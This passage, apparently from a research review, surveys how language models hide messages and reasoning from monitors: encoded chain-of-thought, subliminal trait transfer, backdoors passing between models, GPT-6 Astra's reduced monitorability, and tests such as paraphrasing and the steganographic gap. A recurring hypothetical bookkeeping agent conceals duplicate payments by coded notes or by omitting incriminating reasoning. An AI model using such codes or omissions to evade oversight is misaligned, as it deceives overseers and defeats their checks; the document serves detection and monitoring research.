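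The formula also assumes that rewording creates the signal as often as it destroys it. This is unrealistic for an odd phrase, which a rewriter will often delete but almost never insert into a note that lacked it. If the rewriter deletes the phrase half the time and never adds it, the capacity is about 0.32 bits rather than zero. When the copy sees the phrase, it can be certain that the producer wrote it, and half the requests reach it. The even 50% flip better describes features that ordinary text has about half the time.

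Rewording also can't remove a signal in the producer's actions, and even a rewriter trained to remove hidden content may preserve a signal carried by the text's meaning.

### When a message is there but nobody reads it

In the cases so far, the monitor could easily read the signal. To measure how well current models can write and read hidden messages, researchers usually have one model hide a message in an ordinary-looking answer, ask another to recover it, and count the successes. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* that this count mixes up two abilities, because a message can be lost when either the writer fails to hide it or the reader fails to find it.

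In an October 2026 study, researchers scored encoding and decoding separately. They gave three models, Claude-Haiku-4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-Flash, everyday requests, each with a short private message and a rule for encoding it. There were six rules and 400 texts for each combination of model and rule, making 7,200 responses. Each model then tried to decode its own texts using the rule. Independently, a program with access to the message checked whether it could be reconstructed from the text.

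In 168 cases the program could reconstruct a message that the decoder had missed. The usual method would have recorded these as failures to communicate. In 706 responses the message was present in patterns that the instructions had not specified. Gemini-3.5-Flash wrote 675 of them, more than a quarter of its texts. To check that the program wasn't finding messages by chance, Tailor and colleagues paired 1,500 texts with unrelated private messages, and the program found no matches.

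Counting the unspecified patterns changed the ranking of the models. Before the researchers added these patterns to the program, it could verify messages in 42.8% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's texts, the lowest share of the three models. Afterwards it could verify messages in 71.0% of the same texts, the highest share. The researchers found some of the patterns by looking through the responses, so they call the resulting figures exploratory. They probably missed others. In 946 cases, the decoder recovered the message even though it did not appear openly in the text and the program found no trace of it.

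How many messages were recovered depended heavily on which model was reading. On 158 texts that used one of the unspecified patterns, Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 one. Gemini-3.5-Flash had written 153 of those texts, so it is unclear whether it has an advantage with its own family's signals or is a better reader in general. Much of the difficulty was in knowing where to look. On a mixed set of 72 texts, Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered 5 messages without instructions for finding the hidden symbols and 57 with them.

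A model can give the correct hidden message without having decoded it accurately. When the researchers changed one character of a hidden message, Gemini-3.5-Flash still gave the original message in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in only four. It had apparently filled in the likely text instead of reading every character.

These results measure only ability. The researchers told the models to hide messages and gave writer and reader the same rule, so they supplied the motive, the convention and the cooperation that a real planted signal would need. Tailor and colleagues note that a successful reconstruction shows that the message can be recovered from the text, but doesn't necessarily prove that the model encoded it intentionally. A failed reconstruction doesn't rule out a message, since the program can only check for the patterns it was given.

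The warning about intention matters even more for a one-bit signal. The 1,500 controls are convincing because a private message several letters long is very unlikely to match an unrelated text by accident. A single bit, however, can be "recovered" from any note, because every note either contains the odd phrase or doesn't. Shkolnikov's check would help here by testing whether the phrase appears mostly where it brings an advantage, but a developer would also have to show that the phrase makes the copy score those payments lower.

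### Traits that pass without a sender

The hardest case for any definition of a signal is one where information clearly passes from one model to another without anyone sending it. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in their 2026 *Nature* paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

Researchers told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and basic punctuation. The researchers then trained a student, the same model without the owl instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students showed no such shift when their teacher had no favourite animal or preferred a different one.

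More worrying traits passed the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure computer code, which earlier research had shown can make a model behave badly in general. They removed 34 numbers with sinister or emotional associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student still gave harmful or hostile answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the student was trained instead on correct, innocent-looking reasoning about school mathematics problems, the figure was about 8%.

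The trait passed reliably only when teacher and student came from the same starting model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, but they reportedly share a starting point. Nothing passed when a model read the numbers in its prompt instead of being trained on them. These results suggest that the numbers don't somehow spell out "owl", because any capable model should be able to pick that up.

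Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Their proof assumes that teacher and student start with identical weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and that a small training step gives the teacher a new trait. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher on any material, that step also brings it closer to the trait or, at worst, leaves it where it was. The proof covers only one small step, so it doesn't show how strong the effect will be after full training.

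Later work has made the effect look more fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models from the Qwen and Gemma families and found that the effect depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on while leaving the original weights unchanged. It was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on context. One student named the wolf in about 50% of its answers under the standing instructions it had trained with, and in about 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. Nief and colleagues couldn't examine the OpenAI models behind the most striking original results, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works. They therefore couldn't fully test the claim in their title, but their results are a good reason not to assume that the effect occurs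 in all training.

Later tests have largely supported the finding that teacher and student must start from the same model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A student became much better at counting letters after training on text from a skilled teacher, but a student built on a different model gained nothing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests why. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a network's internal activity to push it towards a trait. Adding one helped a model to predict unrelated text mainly when the vector and the text came from the same model,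 so learning something like the vector should help a student built on that model to imitate the text.

Whether any of this counts as signalling depends on why the patterns are in the numbers. The teacher did not put them there to affect the student. They are a side effect of its fondness for owls, and no earlier round of training preserved them because of their effect on students. They also contain no request. Subliminal learning therefore meets none of the important criteria for a planted signal, and Cloud and colleagues themselves contrast it with steganography, which is deliberate. It isn't much of a cue either, since a model that merely reads the numbers learns nothing from them. It is more like a stag shoving its rival backwards, because the student doesn't respond to the numbers but has its weights changed by training on them.

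A person could exploit the effect by training a teacher model to have some trait and publishing its output for others to train on. This would be deliberate, but it would count as data poisoning because it targets a model's training rather than a monitor's verdict on a particular item.

Subliminal learning still matters for planted signals because it could give the producer and the monitor their shared convention. A monitor should not pick up the convention just by reading the producer's notes, but it might by training on them. Cloud and colleagues note that companies routinely train models on the output of earlier ones, and a company might well build its payment reviewer this way. *Beyond Owls* reports that backdoors, which are hidden responses to a particular trigger, can also pass between models through such data. Leniency towards an odd phrase would be a backdoor of this kind. If the bookkeeping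 agent had it and the reviewer had trained on the agent's harmless notes, the reviewer might acquire it too, without the two exchanging any message about it. Checking the notes for hidden requests would not reveal this. The developer would need to know which model had written the reviewer's training data, and Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations track this.

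## Reasoning written in a code

Encoded reasoning can get past an honest monitor because the only reader who has to understand the code is the producer itself.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it reads everything it has written so far before choosing the next. The network can do only a limited amount of work per token, so on a long problem the model writes down intermediate results and uses them later, much as a person uses pencil and paper. The bookkeeping agent needed its coded total to compare it with the finance department's limit, and because it could read the code back, writing in code did not hinder its reasoning.

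In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) describe encoded reasoning as a model passing information to its future self, as distinct from passing it to another model. They also note that if the code arises during training, the model can learn to write it and respond to it at the same time. A model writing to itself does not have to guess what another copy would choose, as two copies looking for the same odd phrase did.

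Reasoning is hard to hide in a code because of the amount of material involved. The code has to carry every figure and step that the answer depends on, and the text still has to make sense as something else.

### Code, afterthought or silent work

A developer who finds only an address check in the agent's reasoning can't conclude that the reasoning contains a code. The same text could come from post-hoc reasoning, written after the agent had decided to pay, or from internalised reasoning, in which the network does the sum without writing it out.

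The three cases differ in what the text does for the agent. With encoded reasoning, the agent needs these particular words because they hold the sum. With post-hoc reasoning, it doesn't need the text. With internalised reasoning, it needs some text, but almost any would do, because each token gives the network another round of computation. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained models to maintain their performance while writing only dots. Skaf and colleagues reserve the term "load-bearing" for encoded reasoning, where the words themselves hold information that the model uses.

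Liu and colleagues trace post-hoc reasoning to training that rewards a correct answer whether or not the written steps led to it. But they suspect that encoded reasoning comes mainly from training that rewards or penalizes the reasoning text itself.

A better decoder would help with encoded reasoning but not with internalised reasoning, which leaves nothing in the text to decode. Researchers have to look for indirect traces of it instead. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) gave two small Qwen models 50 school mathematics problems under three conditions: a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, a prompt asking for a direct answer, and a prompt with no instruction either way. They compared the models' behaviour on six measures, such as how uncertain the model was about each next token. Without an instruction, the models behaved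 more as they did when asked to reason step by step than when asked for a direct answer.

Singh and colleagues say this is consistent with unwritten reasoning but doesn't prove it, and the evidence may be weaker than they suggest. The first version of their score was also high for single-step sums and factual questions, which need little reasoning, until they corrected for answer length. On a second set of questions, the models typically wrote hundreds of tokens when the prompt gave no instruction, so some of the resemblance may come from reasoning they wrote out.

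### Deleting, rewording and swapping the reasoning

Liu and colleagues (February 2026) found a more direct way to tell the three cases apart. They altered the written reasoning in three ways and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer fell.

Let p be the probability that the model gives its answer after reading its own reasoning. The researchers compare p with the probability of the same answer after each change:

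- p₁, when they tell the model to answer without reasoning;
- p₂, when another model has paraphrased the reasoning;
- p₃, when they replace the reasoning with an equally long piece about an unrelated task.

The three scores are then

Necessity = (log p − log p₁) / −(log p + log p₁)

Paraphrasability = (log p₂ − log p) / −(log p₂ + log p)

Substantivity = (log p − log p₃) / −(log p + log p₃)

All three lie between −1 and 1, and higher is healthier. Suppose the model gives its answer with probability 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 without any. Necessity is then (−0.105 + 2.303) / (0.105 + 2.303) = 0.91, so the model relied heavily on its reasoning. Paraphrasability is −0.84 if a paraphrase lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, and 0 if the paraphrase makes no difference.

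| | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy reasoning | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Encoded reasoning | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised reasoning | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
| Post-hoc reasoning | Near zero | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

Of the three scores, only the one based on paraphrasing reveals encoded reasoning. The other two look normal because the model needs the text and can't use unrelated text in its place.

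A single score means little because the formula magnifies small changes near certainty. A fall from 0.99 to 0.9 gives a necessity of 0.83, almost as high as the score for a fall from 0.9 to 0.1. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each model's scores with those of the same model before they tampered with its training. They report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

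To test the scores, they needed models with known faults. They trained different versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 5,000 worked examples per task. The healthy version learned from ordinary correct reasoning. The encoded version learned from the same reasoning with numbers and key terms replaced according to a fixed codebook. The internalised version learned to write about an unrelated task and then give the right answer. The post-hoc version was given the answer in the question and learned to write reasoning that led to it.

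The three tasks were to find the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, to do sums with dates, and to find the largest connected patch of 1s in a grid. Liu and colleagues chose them because a model can rarely solve them without writing out its reasoning. Qwen3-4B, the model they used to select the tasks, got 18%, 15% and 18% right respectively without reasoning, and 100%, 93% and 92.5% with it.

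This choice matters because models' answers to easy problems often don't depend on their written reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct reasoning from the model Gemma-2-9B, introduced a numerical error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. A necessity score near zero on an easy task is therefore normal. A paraphrase test on such a task would also tell a developer little, because a model that doesn't need its reasoning will still answer correctly after paraphrasing removes any code in it.

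On the difficult tasks, the scores broadly matched Liu and colleagues' predictions. The necessity score identified the post-hoc models, the substantivity score the internalised ones and the paraphrasability score the encoded ones. But the paraphrasability signal was clearest early in training and weakened later, most visibly on the grid task. A developer who tested only the finished model might have missed the encoded reasoning, and Liu and colleagues recommend testing at several points during training. They don't establish why the signal faded. They also found it hard to train encoded and internalised models that stayed accurate, which may explain some of the irregular results.

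The set-up also made detection easier than it would be in practice. The post-hoc models had the answer in the prompt, and it stayed there when the researchers removed the reasoning, so a low necessity score was almost guaranteed. The encoded models had the whole codebook in the prompt. A model that had developed a code by itself would carry the key in its weights, and nobody would know which version of the model counted as healthy. The experiment shows that the scores respond to the right faults when researchers build those faults in, but it doesn't show whether they would detect a code that nobody planned.

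### Penalties on plain words

Such codes can arise without anyone teaching them to a model, because developers sometimes train on the written reasoning as well as the answer. They may do this to make the reasoning pleasant to read for users who see it. A developer who finds a model planning to cheat may also be tempted to penalise the plan. If cheating still earns a reward, the model scores best by continuing to cheat and leaving any mention of it out of the visible reasoning.

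Skaf and colleagues studied this with harmless puzzles and a small Qwen model. They rewarded correct answers and penalised certain words that the model would normally use in its working. In one puzzle, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips without writing "heads" or "tails". In the successful training runs, it learned to write a single letter for each side instead, and the letters differed between runs.

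To test whether the model used the new letters or solved the puzzles internally without them, the researchers wrote the first letter themselves, using the same one for every puzzle whether or not it was right. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they began the line in the same way but let the model write the letter, accuracy stayed at 98%. The model was therefore relying on the letters it wrote.

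In another task, the researchers penalised the model for using the names of characters in a story. The model learned to replace those names and then also replaced names it had never met in training, so it had learned a general habit of substitution rather than a fixed list. Skaf and colleagues worry that a habit like this could form under mild pressure, such as training for pleasant prose, and later conceal dangerous reasoning. Their experiments don't test whether the habit would carry over in this way.

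The monitor in these experiments was only a list of forbidden words. A person who saw one of two letters after every coin flip would soon guess what they stood for, and so would most language models. In a multiplication task, the model just switched to synonyms and look-alike symbols. Skaf and colleagues accept that reasoning can be hidden from one monitor and obvious to another, and define their terms accordingly. They have shown that a penalty can change the words a model uses in its reasoning without changing how it solves the problem. A penalty from a more capable monitor might lead the model to use words that monitor can't understand either, but we can't infer that from experiments with a word list.

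### Hiding and reasoning at the same time

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tests how much hidden reasoning current models can manage on request. It gives them an everyday question to answer openly, a separate problem to solve in secret, and a rule for hiding the working for that problem inside the open answer.

Karpov counted a success only if the hidden answer was correct and the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected nothing. The model also had to fail the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote a row of meaningless dots. These last two conditions exclude problems that the model could have solved without writing out its reasoning.

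He tested five Claude and GPT models on up to four kinds of problem, with 50 problems for each combination. The success rate never exceeded 11%, and for most combinations it was zero. With ordinary visible reasoning, the models solved at least 92% of the problems in 17 of the 18 combinations. The comparison with the dots was especially clear for Claude Opus 4.6, which in 128 cases solved a problem after writing dots but failed to solve it covertly. The reverse never happened.

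Hiding something the model already knows is easier. Karpov also gave 34 models a sequence of numbers and asked them only to conceal it in an answer. Claude Opus 4.5 hid eight single digits perfectly, but got only about 12% of the numbers right with a sequence of 50 digits. Averaged over all lengths, accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5. The models can reason, and some can hide a short message, but the main obstacle seems to be working out a result and concealing the working in the same text, which they can't yet do.

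That is reassuring about a model given an unfamiliar hiding rule in a prompt, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that has practised a code over many rounds of training, as Skaf and colleagues' model had. Some models also refused or ignored the instruction, so the scores were low partly because models were unwilling. Karpov left out models whose internal reasoning he couldn't switch off, including the current Gemini models, and the five he tested on secret problem-solving don't include the strongest models of autumn 2026.

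### Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

A developer has to examine a model's ordinary reasoning to find out whether it has developed a code unprompted. Rewording the text while the model works, as in Liu and colleagues' test, makes the model continue from prose unlike its own, which may distract it even if it uses no code. Anthropic's researchers saw signs of this in an exploratory experiment. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks, with no paraphrasing, cut its accuracy in mathematics by 7%.

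Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* describes how to avoid the problem by training a model on the paraphrases so that it is used to them. The researchers took 10,000 pieces of correct mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They then trained one copy of the base model, the network before its training in reasoning, on the original texts and another copy on the paraphrases. If the layout or word choice had encoded part of the reasoning, for example in a choice between bullets and numbers, the paraphrases would have lacked that part, and the second copy should have done worse.

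The two copies performed almost equally well on a standard set of mathematics problems. Copies that learned to answer without reasoning, or after counting from 1 to 3,000, did poorly. The model therefore needed the content of its reasoning, and rewording preserved most of that content. Anthropic concludes that encoded reasoning plays no significant role in this model's mathematics.

One objection to this conclusion is that the paraphrases may have preserved the code. If every bulleted list becomes a numbered list and every numbered list becomes a bulleted one, a model can still use the distinction. Anwar and colleagues count this as a limitation of the method, which can't detect a code that survives paraphrasing. Anthropic tried to reduce the risk by instructing the paraphrasing model to standardise the format and by letting some of its word choices vary at random.

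The objection matters more when the accuracy gap is larger or the paraphrase is less thorough. If paraphrasing destroys only a fifth of a code and accuracy drops by one percentage point, the whole code could account for five points, assuming the loss is proportional. That would still be a small part of what reasoning contributes when the model does poorly without it. A five-point drop would imply 25 points, which would be a serious warning.

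Anthropic's researchers also raise the possibility that a code helped during training and then became unnecessary. The original model could have used coded steps to discover good methods, which a second model could then learn from plain descriptions. Finally, the test covered only mathematics, where a model has no obvious reason to hide anything, so it can't rule out a code that appears only when the model is planning something its developer would stop.

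A positive result would be just as open to dispute. If the copy trained on paraphrases had done clearly worse, the paraphrases might have been poor teaching material. They can be in a style that the base model has rarely seen, or they can introduce mistakes. In Anthropic's published examples, where the original model wrote that it would double-check a calculation, the paraphrase sometimes read "This is wrong", although the calculation was correct. When the researchers paraphrased the texts in separate chunks, the paraphrases were less consistent in style and accuracy fell, especially for smaller models.

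In another experiment, they deleted words at random from the reasoning before training a smaller base model on it. Deleting 5% of the words did slight harm and deleting 20% did much more, but the harm was about the same for originals and paraphrases. Damaged text is harder to learn from whether or not it contains a code. A developer who finds a gap therefore has to show that it is larger than the gap caused by equally severe damage to text known to contain no code, and such text is hard to find.

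A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* argued that paraphrasing the original model's reasoning as it is produced would be even better evidence, if the model kept its accuracy. That would test the model itself instead of a second one trained on its output. But a loss of accuracy would be hard to interpret, for the same reason that led Anthropic to retrain. The two tests have different weaknesses, so agreement between them would be more convincing than either result alone.

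### Has GPT-6 Astra started to write in code?

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a warning that its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the system card, OpenAI's detailed safety report on the model, shows a significant decline in monitorability at most output lengths, even for a monitor that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

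"Control" here means that a model can follow instructions about how to write its reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary that quotes the system card at length, reports that Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of reasoning texts of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The jump was unexpected because OpenAI had reported earlier in 2026 that models control their reasoning poorly and that more training makes them worse at it. In one small open model, the control score had fallen more than tenfold during training.

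A monitor can miss a model's reasoning even when none of it is in code, and most of the evidence on Astra points to causes of this kind. One is internalised reasoning, which the model does without writing it down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a measurement of how long a competition mathematics problem takes a human if a model that writes no reasoning solves it half the time. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* puts Astra's figure at roughly 30 minutes, while its author would have expected 5 to 9 minutes from the model's general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the test, cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure.

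Astra's design may also play some part. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its data through some of the same layers more than once. This allows more computation before each token, so less of the reasoning has to be written down. The experts Fortune quotes worried mainly that other companies would follow and take the technique much further. OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to Astra's greater intelligence, and denies that the architecture or direct training on the reasoning caused it. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* casts doubt on intelligence as the full explanation, because the decline was larger than earlier models would have suggested. In either case, a looped network can explain why some reasoning goes unwritten, but it gives no reason to expect the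 written reasoning to be in code.

OpenAI also looked for coded reasoning and says it has seen no evidence of it. In one test, Astra had to solve an extra mathematics problem without a monitor noticing. It could solve the problems, but a monitor that was looking for irrelevant mathematics found the working every time. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide its reasoning on tasks that require reasoning, and that the risk is therefore largely limited to harmful tasks that need little or no written reasoning.

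*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* points out a middle case that this inference overlooks. A model can write down useful facts openly and leave out only the incriminating thought. The bookkeeping agent could write an ordinary entry such as "paid this month £14,900, this invoice £4,800, total £19,700". If it never mentioned that the invoice was a duplicate or that the total was under the limit for an investigation, the copy would understand every word and still miss the problem. The reasoning would be incomplete but not encoded, so paraphrasing it would change nothing. Astra's greater control over its reasoning and its tendency to leave out incriminating material fit this description well.

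The case that Astra encodes its reasoning is therefore weak, though OpenAI's tests don't rule it out. They asked the model to hide a particular kind of reasoning from a monitor that knew roughly what to look for. A private shorthand that developed during training might not appear in such a test, because the model would use it out of habit, not on request. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* also speculates that a model with this much control over its reasoning is close to being able to use a code, and lacks only a convention that its later self could decode without a written key. NEST's finding that it is difficult to hide and reason at the same time counts against this forecast for the models Karpov tested.

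### The odd vocabulary of o3

Anwar and colleagues reproduce a well-known passage from the chain of thought of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The wording is so unusual that an outsider can hardly follow it. They say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

Both explanations are credible. If training rewards only the final answer, nothing keeps the model's reasoning in good English. A word that happened to appear in successful attempts may then spread to places where it does nothing, or a word could acquire a private meaning that the model relies on. A reader can't tell which has happened, because the words would look equally out of place in either case.

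Suppose the bookkeeping agent begins to write "lantern" in notes about suppliers. A developer could delete the word, let the agent continue from the edited note, and see whether its decisions change. If they don't, even on hard cases where the agent needs its notes, "lantern" is a verbal tic. For comparison, the developer would also have to delete ordinary words at the same rate, since Anthropic's experiment showed that missing words alone can lower accuracy.

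If the decisions do change, the agent's reasoning depends on the word, but the word still may not be a worrying code. Someone who reads a few hundred notes might notice that "lantern" always appears where two invoices list the same delivery, and conclude that it means "duplicate". It would then be jargon, and the developer could explain it to the monitor. If nobody could work out the meaning without knowing the agent's private convention, the notes would count as encoded reasoning. Whether the agent was also concealing something is a separate question, and Shkolnikov's check of where a behaviour appears could help to answer it.

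A paraphrase test is less conclusive here than for a code hidden in layout, because the paraphrasing model has to interpret "lantern". If it correctly interprets the word as "duplicate", the agent's answer is unaffected and the test detects nothing, even though a weaker monitor would not have understood the original note. If it misinterprets the word, the answer gets worse, even though the word may be jargon that a better reader would have understood. The result depends on how good a reader the paraphraser is, which is one reason Anwar and colleagues prefer to compare readers directly, through the steganographic gap.

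Any of these tests would require many passages of o3's reasoning and the ability to rerun the model on edited versions of them. OpenAI has both, but someone with only a published excerpt can't tell a code from a verbal tic by studying that excerpt more closely.

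## Measuring hidden information by who can use it

A developer who can rerun the bookkeeping agent can test whether "lantern" is a code instead of guessing from the wording. If the agent takes the word to mean that an invoice is a duplicate, reading the note will help it judge the invoice more accurately. An equally able reader who doesn't know the code will gain less from the same note. In February 2026, Anwar and colleagues proposed a measure based on this comparison, and they revised it in April. Unlike the classical definitions of steganography, the measure doesn't require knowing what innocent text looks like.

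The comparison needs two readers. The *receiver* knows the code, if there is one. The *sentinel* is trustworthy and about as capable as the receiver, but doesn't know the code. The developer gives both readers the same text and asks them the same question, to which the developer already knows the correct answer. When a model encodes its reasoning for its own use, the model is also the receiver.

### Usable information

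In standard information theory, an encrypted note contains as much information as the plain version, even if nobody can decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced a measure that counts only what a given class of readers can extract with limited computing power. By this measure, decrypting a note can add information, which no processing can do in the standard theory.

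Anwar and colleagues extend the idea to any task that has a score. Let X be what the reader sees in any case, such as the invoice. Z is the text under examination, Y is the correct answer, and U is the best average score that the reader can reach. The usable information in the text is then

I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

If the score is accuracy, I is the gain in accuracy from seeing the text. It can't be negative, because a reader at its best would ignore a text that doesn't help. Real models don't always do this, so the researchers record a gain of zero whenever a text makes a model's answers worse.

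The *steganographic gap* is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's, I_rec − I_sen. Dividing it by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

1 − I_sen / I_rec

Suppose half the invoices in a test are duplicates, and neither reader can do better than 50% without the agent's note. With the note, the agent gets 95% right and the sentinel 60%. The gains are 0.45 and 0.10, so the gap is 0.35 and the normalised gap is 0.78. The sentinel therefore misses 78% of the accuracy gain that the agent gets from its note. Subtracting each reader's score without the note excludes what it could have worked out from the invoice alone.

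### Coin flips in code

Anwar and colleagues tried the measure on the coin-tracking puzzle that Skaf and colleagues used. They trained three versions of a small Qwen model. One reasoned in plain words, another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third used either "Sun" or "East" for heads and either "Moon" or "West" for tails. The researchers supplied the codewords, so the experiment tests the measure and doesn't show that such codes would arise unprompted.

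Each version then answered puzzles using reasoning that it or another version had written, without adding any steps of its own.

| Receiver, which wrote the reasoning | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No code | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Four codewords | Four codewords | About 0 |
| Two codewords | No code | 0.70 |
| Two codewords | Four codewords | About 0.04 |

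When the four-word model reads its own reasoning, its accuracy rises by 52 percentage points. The two-word model gains 37 points from the same text, which is 29% less (1 − 0.37/0.52 = 0.29). A sentinel that doesn't know the code gains almost nothing, and a sentinel identical to the receiver gains as much as the receiver.

The number of unfamiliar words would not have predicted these results. Two words are unfamiliar to each sentinel: "East" and "West" to the two-word model, and "Sun" and "Moon" to the plain model when it reads the two-word model's reasoning. Yet the gap is 0.29 for the two-word model and 0.70 for the plain model. Presumably the two-word model can read some of the steps and work out the others from them, while the plain model has no readable steps to work from. The researchers conclude that a developer has to measure what a sentinel can extract and can't infer it from the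 size of the codebook.

### The question and the reader both matter

In another experiment, the researchers controlled how much of the text the sentinel could read. They had a larger Qwen model solve problems in writing, then enciphered a varying share of the words with Rot13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The receiver saw the original text and the sentinel saw the enciphered version. When the same model was both receiver and sentinel, the normalised gap was about 0 with no words enciphered, about 0.4 on school mathematics with half enciphered, and 1 with all enciphered.

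To get this result on mathematics, the researchers had to write out every number in words, because Rot13 leaves digits unchanged. They then showed that the gap depends on the question asked. They left the numbers as digits, enciphered 80% of the words, and added a sentence such as "I am in evaluation mode" to about half the texts. The receiver and sentinel both gave the right answer to the problem about 91% of the time, so there was no gap. When asked whether the text mentioned being evaluated, the receiver was right 95% of the time and the sentinel 51%, barely better than guessing.

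A developer could make this mistake with the bookkeeping agent. If the agent's note gives the supplier's payments in digits and uses "lantern" to mean a duplicate, a sentinel can add up the month's total as well as the agent can. A developer who tests both only on the total will find no gap between them and may wrongly conclude that the note contains no hidden information.

A weak sentinel can distort the result even when the text is plain. On school mathematics, the larger Qwen model rose from 32% to 91% after reading its own unenciphered reasoning, and the smaller Qwen model used as the sentinel rose from 15% to 93% with the same text. The smaller model gained more because it started lower, so the gap was −0.19 although both models could read everything. The gap was still slightly negative when a fifth of the words were in cipher, so a developer with this sentinel would have missed a real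 code.

The normalised gap can also rise while the receiver is losing information. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters, then tested whether it and other models could recover a particular detail from the text. With GPT-5 as the sentinel, the normalised gap rose from 0.65 after 5,000 training examples to 1.00 after 6,000. But GPT-4.1's success fell from 87% to about 24% over the same interval, so the unnormalised gap shrank from 0.56 to 0.24. A normalised gap of 1 means only that the sentinel gains nothing from the text, and the receiver may gain very little itself. Looking at both gains is therefore safer than looking at the ratio alone.

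### Loan summaries that anyone can read

The measure should give no positive gap when a text influences a decision through something any reader can notice. Anwar and colleagues tested this with an invented bank, adapting a 2025 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. A Qwen model had to summarise a loan application and then predict the bank's decision from the summary. The bank accepted every Welsh applicant and rejected every English one. A model that judged only by income and expenses would have been right about 70% of the time.

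The researchers trained the model to write warmly about Welsh applicants and coldly about English ones, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. Its predictions became about 90% accurate. The summaries therefore contained useful information, and a developer might suspect that they contained a code.

They then compared the trained model with the original. After reading the summaries, both predicted the decision correctly in 88% of cases. The original model had no training in the supposed code, but it could tell a favourable summary from an unfavourable one. The tone still conveyed a prejudice, but the original model could use it just as well as the trained one.

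The normalised gap was −1.00 even though the sentinel and the receiver performed equally well with the summaries. The receiver gained 11 percentage points from the summary, so this ratio means that the sentinel gained about 22. The sentinel must have started about 11 points lower, when it had only the rest of the application to go on.

When the researchers asked for the applicant's nationality instead, the summary didn't help either model. The trained model had set the tone according to nationality but couldn't infer the nationality from the tone. Here the ability to write a code was separate from the ability to read it, as Tailor and colleagues also found with hidden messages.

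In the original experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model first used a tone that anyone could interpret, then moved after much longer training to a code that was harder for an untrained model to read. Anwar and colleagues couldn't train their model stably for that long, so they observed only the first stage. Their result therefore doesn't show that a model which starts with tone will keep using it.

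They also planted six private codes in loan summaries to see whether the measure would detect them. In one code, headings in capitals meant the applicant was English, and headings in lower case meant the applicant was Welsh. The receiver, which had learned the code from examples, made no mistakes. The sentinel, which had learned to make loan decisions from 1,500 ordinary summaries, was right in 48 to 74% of cases, depending on the code. All six codes produced a gap, ranging from 27 to 52 percentage points.

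The largest of these gaps was partly an artefact of writing style. The summaries with coded headings were longer and more hesitant than the ones the sentinel had trained on, and it approved nearly everything. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%. This removed about a third of the gap without giving the sentinel any information about the code.

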